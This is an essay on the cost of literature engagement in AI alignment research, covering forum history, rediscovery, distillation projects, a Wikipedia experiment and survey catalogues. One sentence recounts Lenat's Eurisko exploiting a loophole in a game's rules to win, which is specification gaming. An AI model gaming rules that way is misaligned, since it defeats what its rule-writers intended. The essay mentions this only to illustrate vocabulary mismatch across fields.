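# Reducing the cost of literature engagement for alignment researchers

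## Forum research and the cost of using earlier literature

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend. Much of this research first appears in posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. These posts often include little or no discussion of earlier work, and critics complain that they repeat results already published elsewhere. The complaint concerns literature engagement, which means finding earlier work, understanding it, and stating how one's own work relates to it. This takes hours that a researcher could spend on research. Four proposals are meant to reduce that time or ensure that researchers engage with the literature: clearer explanations of existing research, survey papers and databases, a required related-work section (which describes earlier work and how the new work differs), and search with language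 models. An opposing view is that researchers should start working on a problem before reading about it.

### How alignment research came to the forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. Some of its users posted mathematical work on decision theory, the formal study of how an agent should choose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky also founded, later built a separate forum for such work, partly because academics it sent to LessWrong wondered why decision theory shared a site with cryonics and Harry Potter. Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) traces many of the new forum's early users to LessWrong and to a closed email group on decision theory.

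MIRI had another reason. A few months before the forum opened to outside contributors, Benja Fallenstein's first post there, *Welcome!*, explained that MIRI had several unpublished results. The technical part was easy enough to write up, but motivating each result and supplying enough context for a stand-alone report took effort. Much of that effort was unnecessary on a forum whose readers already shared the background assumptions. Supplying context is a large part of the purpose of a paper's introduction and related-work section, so the forum spared its contributors some of the work that critics now wish had been done. LaVictoire also ruled general machine learning, general mathematical logic and non-technical philosophy off topic unless a post applied them directly to the forum's problems. That kept the discussion focused, and probably also meant that regular readers met little of the neighbouring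 literature there.

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum opened to the public in March 2015 (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). The AI Alignment Forum, built by the LessWrong team, later replaced it, with a beta version on 10 July 2018 and a full launch on 29 October (EA Forum, *AI Alignment Forum*). Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, named an easier start for newcomers as one of the core goals. In the site's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), the team explained that it preferred a forum to a journal or conference because posts are published immediately, ratings by many readers serve as peer review, and work is easy to share. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, and the team hoped that the site would serve as the field's "archive and library".

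Speed still draws people to the forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and he likened three months in frontier AI to three years in other fields. The same article reports three reasons that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had heard from non-academic safety researchers for staying away from machine-learning venues: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write a machine-learning paper, and they were too busy. Only the last reason is about time. Machine-learning researchers in general also post preprints before review, but they usually intend a preprint for a conference and write it with the conference's demands in mind.

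### What each format demands

NeurIPS (2026), one of the three large machine-learning conferences, tells its reviewers to ask whether a paper makes clear how it differs from previous contributions, with relevant citations. ICML (2026) asks for the same, and gives a paper with "well-known results" as an example of what deserves the lowest score. It also tells reviewers that a complete list of citations is often unnecessary, and that they should consider whether a missing work would change the paper's conclusions. ICML is stricter about authors' own overlapping work. According to its *Peer-review Ethics*, authors who fail to cite and discuss a related paper they have submitted at the same time risk rejection without review.

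The Alignment Forum's FAQ contains no comparable rule. It considers a thought suitable if the author would raise it at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab, which doesn't require a bibliography. Between 50 and 100 members can post without review, and everyone else needs a member or an administrator to approve or promote their work. According to a draft of the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, moderators are more likely to accept a newcomer's first submission if it builds on relevant earlier discussion, but this means discussion on LessWrong itself. In *An Alignment Journal*, their announcement of a peer-reviewed journal for the field, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay argue that forums and preprint servers avoid the slowness of older institutions but generally give up quality certification to do so.

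Conference authors are not required to know the forums. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide excused authors for not knowing work that had not passed peer review, including papers available only as preprints. It encouraged them to cite such work if they knew of it, and forbade reviewers to reject a paper for not comparing its results with that work. An ICLR author could therefore unknowingly repeat a result from an Alignment Forum post without breaking any rule. NeurIPS is stricter. Its 2026 handbook treats preprints like published papers and requires authors to cite and discuss any paper that influenced them. Repetition can happen in both directions, although most complaints concern the forums.

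### Rediscovery

Rediscovery means producing a result or method that already existed, without drawing on the earlier version. Cases of rediscovery differ considerably in how much effort they waste and in what would have prevented them. Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations to tell whether the model represents a statement as true.

If another group has already trained the same kind of classifier on similar models and reached the same conclusion, her work duplicates theirs exactly. More often, the overlap is partial. The earlier group may have used the method to detect grammatical features, for example, so only her application is new. She then loses the weeks she spent on the method, but the rest of her work is still useful.

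She may also call her classifier a "belief reader" where earlier authors wrote of a "probe". This is renaming, giving an existing concept a new term, and it can accompany any degree of overlap. Her own search for "belief reader" returns nothing, which she may take as a sign that the idea is new. Once her post is out, the damage spreads to other people, since anyone who searches under one name will miss the work under the other. (An author who knows the old term and prefers a new one causes the same confusion for later readers without having rediscovered anything.)

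In the last case, the researcher misses a useful tool from another field. Suppose she tests two hundred classifiers and wants to know which of the successes are due to chance. Statisticians have standard corrections for this. If she doesn't know about them, she might spend three weeks devising a weaker one, which would rediscover part of their method. Giving up on the question would be a greater loss, even though it involves no rediscovery. Checking whether her result is novel wouldn't reveal the problem, because nobody has published that result before. She would have to search for help with a sub-problem, in a literature she may not know exists.

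Two other practices can look like rediscovery. One is deliberate replication, in which a researcher repeats an earlier result to see whether it holds. The other is using earlier work without citing it. That deprives the earlier author of credit and the reader of context, but it wastes none of the researcher's own time, and no search tool would have helped. A post with no references could be any of the three, so a count of missing citations is a poor measure of rediscovery. Work done at nearly the same time should also be treated separately, because the earlier version may not have been available when the later project began. Conferences handle this with a cut-off date. ICLR, for example, treated papers published within about two months of its deadline as contemporaneous and did not require authors to compare their work with them.

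### Finding, understanding, relating

Engaging with literature takes three kinds of work, and a researcher can fail at any of them. The first is finding the right paper or post. The second is understanding it, which means working out what it claims and whether the claim holds. The third is relating it to one's own project, which means working out what is the same, what differs, and whether the difference matters.

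A comment under the Alignment Forum's FAQ illustrates the first two. The commenter came to the field in late 2021, took the FAQ's list of four introductory series literally, and began with the first, an illustrated series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. The commenter found it a confusing introduction and did not immediately know of anything important to read outside the four. One newcomer's experience proves little about the field, but it does show that someone can know where to start from a reading list and still struggle to understand the reading.

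Distillation re-explains existing research so that other people can understand it faster. Survey papers and databases are meant mainly to help researchers find earlier work. A good survey also helps them understand and relate the works it covers, because its author has sorted and compared them. Language-model search is also meant to help researchers find work, and some tools also check whether an idea is new, which is part of relating it to earlier work.

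A required related-work section makes the author relate the project to earlier papers, which spares each reader from doing the comparison alone. It doesn't make finding, understanding or relating the papers any easier for the author. The requirement is meant to ensure that the author finds and understands the papers, and whether it does depends on how easily someone can write a passable section without reading much.

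### When a search pays

Whether to search at all depends on the project. A simple inequality, devised as an illustration and filled with invented numbers, shows what matters. A search pays when

p × r × (1 − v) × W > S

where W is the number of hours of work at stake and S the number of hours that the search takes. The chance that relevant earlier work exists is p, and r is the chance that the researcher finds it and recognises it for what it is. The remaining term, v, is the share of its value that the work keeps even if it turns out to be a repeat, for instance because it confirms the result or trains the person who did it. The left side gives the hours that a search saves on average.

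Suppose a researcher is planning a 200-hour project. There is a one-in-five chance that relevant earlier work exists and, if it does, an even chance that the researcher would find and recognise it in a 10-hour search. If the project repeated that work, it would keep 30 per cent of its value. The search would therefore save an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 200 = 14 hours, for a net gain of only 4 hours. If the chance that earlier work exists were one in ten, the expected saving would fall to 7 hours and the search would lose 3 hours.

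If a machine does the search in one hour but finds less, so that r falls to 0.3, the saving falls to 8.4 hours but the net gain rises to 7.4 hours. Adding the long search afterwards would not make sense here. If it raised r from 0.3 to 0.5, it would take 10 hours and save only a further 5.6. It would save more time than it takes only on projects of more than about 360 hours.

The one-hour search therefore saves the most hours, so a researcher who counts only her own time will choose it. But the ten-hour search prevents more rediscovery. With no search, 20 per cent of such projects would unknowingly repeat or overlap with existing work. A one-hour search reduces this to 14 per cent, and a ten-hour search to 10 per cent.

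For only 20 hours of work, neither search saves as much time as it takes. The long search takes 10 hours and saves 1.4, while the short one takes 1 hour and saves 0.84. On these numbers, the long search breaks even at about 143 hours of work and the short one at about 24, so a researcher who spends two or three days on a post may be quite reasonable in not searching.

The saving depends heavily on r, which is the chance of finding the earlier work multiplied by the chance of recognising its relevance. Suppose a search tool returns the right paper nine times in ten, but the researcher who sees it recognises its relevance only three times in ten, because it comes from another field and uses different terms. Then r = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the saving on the 200-hour project is about 7.6 hours. A perfect search tool would raise this to 8.4 hours, while doubling the chance of recognition to 0.6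 would raise it to 15.1. In this case, an explanation that connects the two fields' vocabularies would help more than better search. Better search would save the most time when the researcher knows the neighbouring field well but has not come across the paper.

The inequality includes only the researcher's own hours. It omits the time readers spend working out that a post repeats an older paper, and the time everyone later spends learning two names for one idea. It also treats earlier work only as a way to save time, whereas a tool from another field may make possible a result that the researcher would never have reached. These omissions make searching look less worthwhile than it is. However, the inequality also omits a risk of searching. A researcher who mistakes a surface resemblance for a match may abandon a good project, and this mistake becomes more likely as a search returns more results.

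## Explaining existing research more clearly

A researcher can find the right paper and still get nothing from it, because it is hard to follow or its relevance to her problem is unclear. A good distillation adds the examples and motivation that the original left out.

### Research debt

The best-known case for distillation, *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), comes from machine learning. It borrows from the idea of technical debt, the problems programmers leave for later when they write software quickly. It takes work for one person to understand another's idea, and either the author or the reader has to do that work, which Olah and Carter call interpretive labour. Research debt builds up when authors leave it undone, because every reader must then do it alone.

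The debt matters more as a field grows. In a group of N researchers who all want to follow each other's work, each person explains their own ideas once but has to understand everyone else's. Olah and Carter estimate each person's effort as roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining and b the effort of understanding one colleague. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member spends 20 hours on a write-up and 4 hours on understanding each colleague. If everyone instead spent 40 hours writing, the reading time might fall to 3 hours per colleague. Each member's total would then rise from 56 hours to 67 in a group of 10, but fall from 216 hours to 187 in a group of 50. The extra writing saves time overall when each member has more than 20 colleagues.

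This fits the history of the alignment forums. MIRI's researchers could reasonably skip explanations when they wrote for a small circle that shared their assumptions, but the same habit wastes much more of readers' time with several hundred contributors. No single author has much reason to change it, though, because her extra 20 hours save time only for her colleagues. Olah and Carter think this lack of incentive is the main reason good researchers don't distil. They give less weight to baser motives, such as wanting one's work to look difficult. They add that a distiller has no career path, because colleagues don't regard the work as a real research contribution.

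No literature search can eliminate all research debt. Olah and Carter observe that some researchers have a much more developed version of an idea than anyone has shared publicly, often because journals don't publish that kind of work. Outsiders can't find these refinements, so they can only repeat the work unless someone who knows the idea writes it down.

Few people can explain research well. A good explanation often transforms the idea, and Olah and Carter think this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They conclude that a field can't leave the work to non-experts or to a single textbook author, who would have too many ideas to rework from scratch.

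Olah helped launch Distill, the online journal that published their essay and other work of this kind. One Distill article explained where t-SNE, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, comes from and let readers watch its behaviour in interactive graphics. A paper that merely applies t-SNE might report only that certain settings gave a meaningful picture. Oderinwale (2025) writes in *Distilling Research at Scale* that each such Distill article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualisation expert. The journal stopped in 2021, largely because of burnout, and Oderinwale found that it still had no successor. She suggests reducing the work by making explanations reusable, so that an applied paper could embed an existing graphic instead of needing a new one.

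Distill mainly served technical researchers, particularly those in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. Most later alignment projects trained beginners or informed the public.

### Wentworth's call for distillers

The alignment researcher John Wentworth brought the idea to his own field in *Call For Distillers* (2022). He described many technical alignment researchers as "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their ideas, and used his own work as an example. He had published a result about abstraction about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because a decent explanation took that long to write, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good. He also hadn't yet written a post that explained well why the result was interesting, which readers need to know to judge whether it bears on their own projects.

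Wentworth proposed that other people take over part of this work. An independent distiller would pick published research, explain what it is for, invent new examples and reduce the mathematics to its main intuition. He gave the example of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, though for a somewhat more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller would work directly with a researcher or a small team and regularly write up what they were thinking and why. Mark Xu had done this for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth expected an adjunct to save the team time, make its reasoning visible to outsiders and speed up the research by supplying good examples.

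Either role could plausibly reduce rediscovery. An independent distiller makes it easier to recognise that a published result is relevant, while an adjunct writes up unpublished thinking so that other people can find it. But Wentworth was writing about explaining alignment research. Where forum posts repeat results from another field, such as statistics or mainstream machine learning, a distiller would have to explain that field's work to alignment researchers.

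Wentworth thought the scarce skills were inventing intuitive examples while reading a mathematical argument and extracting the story that makes the argument work. A distiller must also write or draw clearly, and do most of the work of making the research understandable, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to spend much effort. Adjuncts need to write quickly and often, without too much perfectionism. Wentworth expected finding a team to be the hardest step for them.

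Some readers doubted that distillation was a separate activity from research. One commented that researchers also read things, get confused and become less confused, but might not write up how they did it. Someone preparing an explanation may also discover that the source is wrong, which is original research. Another reader thought the idea suited mathematics, where a theorem can be correct but badly written up. This reader saw conceptual alignment work as more like a long exchange of arguments and replies, in which it is hard to say where explaining stops. Distillation is one proposed remedy for renaming existing ideas, but the same reader asked why alignment needed a new word for what other fields call "writing", "teaching" and "explaining".

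If distillation and research require such similar skills, good distillers will be hard to keep. A commenter on *Another call for EA distillers* (2022), a follow-up appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that most people who could become good distillers become researchers instead, for reasons such as status and impact. The commenter thought that a newcomer could still write a good distillation, if not a great one.

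### The contest, the courses and their critics

Within three weeks of Wentworth's post, an effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a distillation contest inspired by it. Students from 26 universities submitted 48 entries, excluding revisions and duplicates. Five people working in alignment judged the contest, with two scoring each entry. They rated depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. They could also add unlimited points for an "X-factor", meaning qualities the other criteria didn't cover.

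Some judges were more generous than others, so the organisers divided each score by that judge's average. A score of 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. The organisers ranked the adjusted scores, added each entry's two ranks, and gave prizes to the entries with the lowest totals. They also looked at entries on which the judges had disagreed, and gave $500 to one whose scores had been recorded wrongly.

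Adam Khoja of Berkeley won with an explanation of *Selection Theorems*, a forum post by Wentworth. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with an explanation of *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a paper from mainstream computer vision. Distillations of this kind could bring outside results to alignment researchers. There were also six prizes of $500, nine of $250 and three honourable mentions.

The main organiser spent 60 to 80 hours on the contest and other people spent about 70, or roughly three hours per entry, not counting the students' own time. The organiser thought this worthwhile if it led a few more people into AI safety careers, and the evidence offered was about recruitment. Most of the Berkeley entries came from people who had not dealt with the group before. After consulting Wentworth, the organiser thought the winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme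 for alignment researchers. The organiser, who had not studied computer science, found the entries helpful, as did a couple of other people, but reported no case of a researcher using an entry in later work.

The judging couldn't fill that gap, because people who work in alignment can tell whether an explanation is correct but are badly placed to tell whether it would help someone who doesn't yet understand the subject. Another forum user suggested testing this directly by sitting next to a member of the intended audience, asking them to think aloud as they read, and observing what works and what doesn't.

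SERI MATS also made distillation part of its training, and *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) set out a six-week course on it. Participants would spend the first two weeks forming a hypothesis about what makes a distillation helpful, then apply it to a distillation of their own and review the result in the last week. The organisers said they were not sure what makes a distillation great.

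*How to get people to produce more great exposition* (2022) criticised both Wentworth's call and the contest. It said that basically nobody knew how to produce good explanations reliably, that people could not easily learn this alone, and that this ignorance was the central problem. Encouragement and prize money would therefore yield a lot of mediocre explanations. The post called mentoring more realistic, but said it would be hard to scale and would keep the mentors' insights within a small circle. It favoured studying explanation as a science, so that people might eventually learn it as dependably as students now learn to write mathematical proofs.

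Wentworth broadly agreed, and conceded that his call had not addressed the main bottleneck. He was more hopeful about identifying good explainers, because their work is public and people with less expertise can judge it. He thought the main danger was that readers would wrongly believe they had understood, and suggested they check by using what they had learned. Another commenter was harsher, saying that most of the distillations they had seen on the forum, including many of their own, had been useful as learning exercises but "completely useless for most other people".

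A reviewer who later commented under *Call For Distillers* came to a similar view. Some of the distillations that followed were great, but many were mediocre, and the reviewer had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. Writing an explanation is a natural way to learn a subject, so most of the people writing them were not yet skilled, and good distillations became harder to pick out. Weak explanations make it harder to engage with the literature because each one is another post to search through.

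The reviewer did not think any of this counted against Wentworth's argument, because Wentworth had asked for distillers who would invest in a rare skill, and contests and course assignments produced distillations instead. That seems right, and it also means the 2022 wave is poor evidence of what skilled distillers could do, since few of its participants seem to have been skilled.

### AISafety.info

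AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, paid people to distil research full time. Rob Miles started the website, which answers questions about the risks of AI. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* (2023) offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months to summarise ideas from across the alignment field and link to fuller sources. The team planned a second round for July to October 2023, with at least five places at the same pay.

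After two rounds of fellowships, the site had 280 published answers and hundreds of drafts, according to *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch* (2023). Some answers were older than the fellowships, so it is unclear how many came from the fellows. AISafety.info's funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, lists grants of about $46,000 and $54,000 for the fellowships. A team member put the traffic at 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days, before any serious attempt to promote the site.

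The team did not report how many of these visitors were researchers. It wrote for "all audiences", from complete beginners to people looking for a way into research. But the fellowship announcement mainly argued that a single place to send newcomers would get more of them well started, save time and so lead to more progress. It also presented the writing as a way for aspiring researchers to learn. Working researchers stood to benefit mostly indirectly, through better-prepared newcomers.

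Even the introductory material was hard to write for everyone. A reader of the soft launch complained that the section for people new to AI safety would lose anyone without a background in AI. The team agreed and described a trade-off between leaving gaps in the argument, running too long and covering too little. An answer written under those constraints can teach a newcomer that an idea already has a name, but is much less likely to show a specialist that someone in another field has already proved her theorem.

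The team intended to hold a third fellowship, but its finances have since become precarious. Stampy's AI Safety Info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal that was online in May 2026, describes a "skeleton crew" that costs $6,000 a month, half the usual amount. The appeal had raised $395 of the $40,000 it sought. The team was committed to finishing an improved chatbot and a video with Miles. The appeal listed more articles last among the things further money would fund, and did not mention fellowships.

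### A randomised experiment with Wikipedia

None of these projects compared researchers' work with and without an explanation. The closest experiment is *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017), which used chemistry to test whether new encyclopedia articles change what scientists write. Chemistry PhD students looked for gaps in Wikipedia using textbooks and syllabuses at universities such as Harvard and Cambridge. Wikipedia already covered 93 per cent of the advanced undergraduate topics, but only 47 per cent of the master's-level topics. PhD students then wrote 43 articles on missing graduate-level topics for $100 each. The articles averaged about 240 words.

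Thompson and Hanley uploaded a randomly chosen half of the articles, nearly all in January 2015, and kept the other half as a control group. They then measured how closely the wording of chemistry papers in Elsevier's journals resembled that of each article. They did this for papers from the six months before the upload and for papers from a six-month period that began three months after it.

Before the upload, the average similarity between a paper and a control article was 1.48 on a scale where identical wording would score 100. The score then fell by 0.0255 points for the control articles, as the topics and vocabulary of chemistry drifted, but rose by 0.0075 points for the uploaded articles. The difference of 0.033 points is the estimated effect of uploading an article. It was statistically significant and equal to about 2 per cent of the average score. Thompson and Hanley roughly estimate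 that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent, assuming that the influence fell on the 4 per cent of papers most similar to the article.

The effect was largest in papers' introductions and weak in their methods sections, which suggests that chemists used the articles mainly to put their work in context. The papers cited in the uploaded articles also appeared to gain citations. They received 91 per cent more than the papers cited in the control articles under two of the statistical models, but the difference was not significant under a third, ordinary least squares.

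Thompson and Hanley also ran a second wave with 45 articles on econometrics. These drew less than a thirtieth as many views as the chemistry articles, which left too little statistical power to detect an effect, so they moved the results to an appendix. An explanation of a technical result in a smaller field such as alignment would probably also have few readers.

The chemistry results are good evidence that a short, public explanation can change how scientists write, but they don't show that scientists repeat less work. Suppose a chemist is planning a synthesis that, according to one of the uploaded articles, someone has already carried out. If she learns this from the article and drops the project, she publishes no paper, and the similarity score doesn't capture the repetition she avoided. If she overlooks it and publishes the same synthesis, her paper resembles the article, and the score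 counts the repeated work as influence.

The timing also makes the experiment a poor guide to rediscovery. Many of the papers that appeared within nine months of the upload must have come from projects already under way. The researchers could still rewrite an introduction, but it was too late to choose a different question. Thompson and Hanley suggest that the window may have been too short to detect changes in method. They also point out that an author may cite a paper after reading only the Wikipedia article about it, so the extra citations don't show that chemists engaged with the earlier papers.

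The experiment is more encouraging about renaming. If authors adopt the wording of a public explanation, fewer may coin their own terms, and a search for the common term will find more of the relevant work. Thompson and Hanley didn't test this, and their score covers all kinds of shared wording, not just the names of concepts. Finding out whether distillation reduces rediscovery would require counting repeated results directly.

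### Explanations on demand

Olah and Carter assume that a skilled person spends many hours so that many readers can each save a little time. Language models weaken that assumption, because a researcher can ask a model to explain a paper in the terms of her own field, and ask again when she gets stuck. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* distinguishes explanation from teaching because a written explanation must work by itself, while a teacher can respond to a student's confusion. A model can also respond to confusion, and it can explain a result that interests only three people, for whom no distiller could justify a week's work.

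In 2023, AISafety.info was already building an "automated distiller", a chatbot that searches a collection of alignment documents and summarises the results with citations. It was meant to answer questions too uncommon for the site's human-written pages. The team was still trying to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Readers who need a paper explained would have trouble noticing these errors, though they would have the same trouble with a beginner's mistakes in a forum post.

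A published explanation by an expert still has some advantages over private explanations from a model. Other experts can correct it publicly, and its readers learn the same terms, which they wouldn't if each got an explanation in their own vocabulary. A model also can't explain an idea that nobody has written down, so someone like Wentworth's adjunct distiller would still need to help write up the refinements that researchers keep to themselves.

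## Reviewing and cataloguing the field

A distillation explains one idea and helps only the researchers who come across it. Survey papers and catalogues cover many works, so a researcher can find out what exists before she knows exactly what to look for. They are most useful where relevant work is scattered. To check whether her result is new, a researcher may have to search journals, preprints, company blogs and forum posts, and each community may have its own name for the idea. When researchers do this alone, they repeat much of the same search. An expert can do it once for everyone, and will probably do it better because she already knows the terms neighbouring communities use.

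In the earlier invented example of a 200-hour project, a 10-hour search saved an expected 14 hours, for a net gain of 4. If a good survey let the researcher find just as much in 2 hours, her net gain would rise to 12. At 8 hours saved per project, a survey that took 800 hours to write would make up for that time after 100 such projects. A narrow topic may never attract that many, so broad surveys are easier to justify. But they have less room for the details a researcher needs to tell whether a particular result already exists.

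### How a survey can prevent rediscovery

A survey's table of contents can help someone who doesn't know the right search term. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the mechanisms inside neural networks. It separates methods that take a network apart and work out what each part does from methods that start with a human concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. A researcher who calls her classifier a "belief reader" could recognise her project in the description of concept-based methods. She would learn from the headings under it that the usual word is "probe", and that probes need carefully chosen data and detect correlations, not causes.

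A catalogue can also link similar work that goes by different names. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* does this with "see also" lines. Its "steering" entry covers ways of changing a language model's internal representations or output probabilities without modifying its weights. Its "activation engineering" entry covers ways of modifying a model's internal activations to steer its outputs. These descriptions overlap heavily, but the steering entry lists 4 works and the activation engineering entry lists 15. Without the cross-reference, someone who found only the steering entry would miss most of these works.

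Surveys can show which problems are still open and why. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is a structured literature review covering each stage of risk management. It separates problems on which scientists have no consensus from cases where AI developers' practices conflict with established risk-management frameworks. This distinction helps a researcher choose a project. A lack of consensus is a reason to do new research, but if practices conflict with an established framework, another field already has a method that she should read about before devising her own.

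Failures are harder to find than successes, because people often don't write them up. Arb Research therefore tracks approaches that didn't work and keeps a "graveyard" of inactive ones. This could save a researcher from repeating an attempt that someone else abandoned, provided she can also find out why they gave up.

### What the surveys include

A survey's scope affects what a researcher learns from it. *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 interpretability survey by Räuker and colleagues, had 21 subsections. Only one was about circuits, groups of connected components that together carry out a computation, although circuits were a main interest of interpretability researchers in AI safety. Only four relied significantly on work from that community. Counting subsections is a crude measure, since the authors chose how to divide the subject, but a researcher who had read only about circuits would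 have missed most of the methods in the survey.

Sharkey and colleagues chose a narrower scope. They briefly describe older work on models designed to be interpretable and on methods that explain a model's individual decisions, then concentrate on mechanisms. The contributors come from safety nonprofits, AI companies and universities, and Apollo Research combined their views into one text. A review written this way is good for learning what experts consider unsolved, but less suited to checking whether particular work exists, because the selection depends on what those experts know and think important.

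Ji and colleagues' *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* covers the whole field, from training methods to governance. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is also broad, but its compilers paid much more attention to forums. For the year to 30 November 2025, they went through every alignment preprint in the main online archive, all Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter. According to the methods section, they included about 700 of the more than 2,000 links they collected. They were not specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry, though more than thirty named people, many of them alignment researchers, gave comments or other help.

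That method makes the catalogue a good place to look for recent forum-based alignment work, but it leaves two gaps that matter for rediscovery. The compilers tried to include early and half-formed ideas but admit that they mostly captured work that someone could already write a paper about. They also defined AI safety by its purpose, as technical work intended to prevent large unintended harms from future AI systems, so the catalogue may omit people who solved the same problem for another reason.

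### *Alignment Gaps*

In the forum post *Alignment Gaps*, an Ericsson employee tried to fill the second of these gaps for four topics from a 2024 alignment course. The author matched mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, AI safety via debate with the study of argumentative dialogue, and cooperative AI with research on algorithmic fairness. The fourth topic, value alignment, concerns making an AI's preferences agree with people's. The author matched it with computational social choice, the study of how to combine many individual preferences into one decision.

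The most detailed example is AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems exchange statements about a question and a human judges which gave the better information. Argumentation researchers had already studied formal versions of such exchanges for about two decades. Their models define what counts as a claim, which moves are legal (such as assertions, challenges and concessions), who may reply to what, and how to decide which claims stand at the end. The original debate preprint did not mention this research, although others have since used methods from argumentation research to formalise debate. A researcher who wants to know whether certain rules favour true claims could start from these models instead of designing her own framework.

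The comparison with formal verification is looser. Verification translates a network into logical formulas and then proves statements of the form "if the input belongs to this set, the output belongs to that set". Like mechanistic interpretability, it is meant to establish what a network does and whether people can trust it. Critics usually object that the tools don't work on large networks. The author replies, citing a personal communication, that the tools can verify properties of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds. This only partly answers the objection, because leading language models are far larger.

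Most of these cases involve missing a potentially useful tool rather than repeating a result. The author identifies neighbouring fields and people to read, but doesn't match any particular alignment result with an earlier version of it, or try to show in detail how the academic work would solve alignment problems. The author searched quickly and admits to knowing formal methods better than machine learning. For cooperative AI, the author found that the main preprint already covered related work well.

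One reader objected that some of the comparisons were like asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite one on mice. A psychologist should know that research on mice exists, but not every paper needs to discuss it. The author replied that researchers don't need to cite everything generally relevant, and should use similar keywords to look for closely related work. However, the author also complains in the post that the relevant academic papers don't use alignment terms, so a keyword search will often miss them. Readers first need a source for the other field's terms, and the post is a good one. The critic learned of argumentation games from the post, and another reader found several unfamiliar papers in it, but neither said that this had changed a research project.

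### Looking for unintended safety research

*Alignment Gaps* drew on academic fields that its author already knew to consult. A more ambitious proposal is to search technical AI research systematically for results that matter to safety but weren't produced for that purpose. An early example is Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which found a loophole in the rules of a role-playing game and used it to win the US national championship in 1981 and 1982. Safety researchers now call this specification gaming, meaning that a system satisfies the literal rules in a way the rule-writers didn't want, but searching old papers for that term would not turn up Lenat's work.

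The main obstacle is the amount of reading. AI researchers produced hundreds of thousands of English-language publications between 2010 and 2020. If there were 300,000 and an expert spent two minutes on each abstract, the first pass would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The expert would still miss papers whose abstracts didn't show a connection to safety. Few people have the expertise, and most of them would rather do something else. Open submissions would spread the work, but someone would have to sort through many poor suggestions. Language models could do the first pass with less human effort, which is one reason people are now interested in using them to build databases.

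Starting with a specific safety problem would probably be better than starting with the whole literature. An expert could describe the problem without alignment terms, ask which other fields face it, and search those fields using their own vocabulary. This would turn up fewer unexpected papers, but the expert would know why each match mattered.

### Age, detail and use

Surveys go out of date quickly in a field that produces this much research. The survey by Ji and colleagues appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and reached a journal two years later. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues cited nine recent reviews of mechanistic interpretability and related topics, seven of them from 2024. Newcomers to the subject now have many reviews to read before they reach the research itself.

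People also repeat the work of classifying the field. A postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, posted *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* as a rough outline. One commenter replied that they and their colleagues had done something similar the year before, in a paper that linked to other overviews. The two overviews may differ in useful ways, and writing one may help its author learn the field. But separate overviews split the effort that could go into keeping one up to date, and they may use different names for the same area.

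An old survey can still be worth reading. Suppose that two years after publication, the survey in the earlier example helps the researcher find and recognise relevant work only 35 per cent of the time, down from 50. Spending two hours with it would save her an expected 9.8 hours. The net gain of 7.8 hours is still more than the 4 she gains from a 10-hour search without it. But if she stopped there, the share of such projects that unknowingly repeat or overlap with earlier work would be 13 per cent instead of 10. If researchers treat a survey as complete, it can therefore save them time while making rediscovery more common.

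Regular updates help with this. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* was the third annual edition, and a reply under it mentions a plan to update it continuously. The compilers also publish their data and processing code, so someone else could continue the work.

Lack of detail is harder to fix. Arb Research lists 18 works on unlearning (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model). The entry also includes the reasoning behind the approach, the names of people who work on it, an estimate of their number, and a paper criticising how researchers evaluate it. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can relearn removed knowledge will see several promising titles, including one on the reversibility of unlearning and one on relearning. But the entry doesn't cover what these papers found, under what conditions, or whether their findings agree. She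 has to read them to learn whether her planned experiment would add anything.

The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lets readers start from a problem instead. For example, it links 24 research agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 to the difficulty of making an AI system accept shutdown or modification. The links are the compilers' guesses about which problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded, so the counts don't measure progress. Overviews of priorities are even less detailed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, groups some of its priorities by policy area, which is more useful to a government deciding what to fund than to a specialist checking one theorem.

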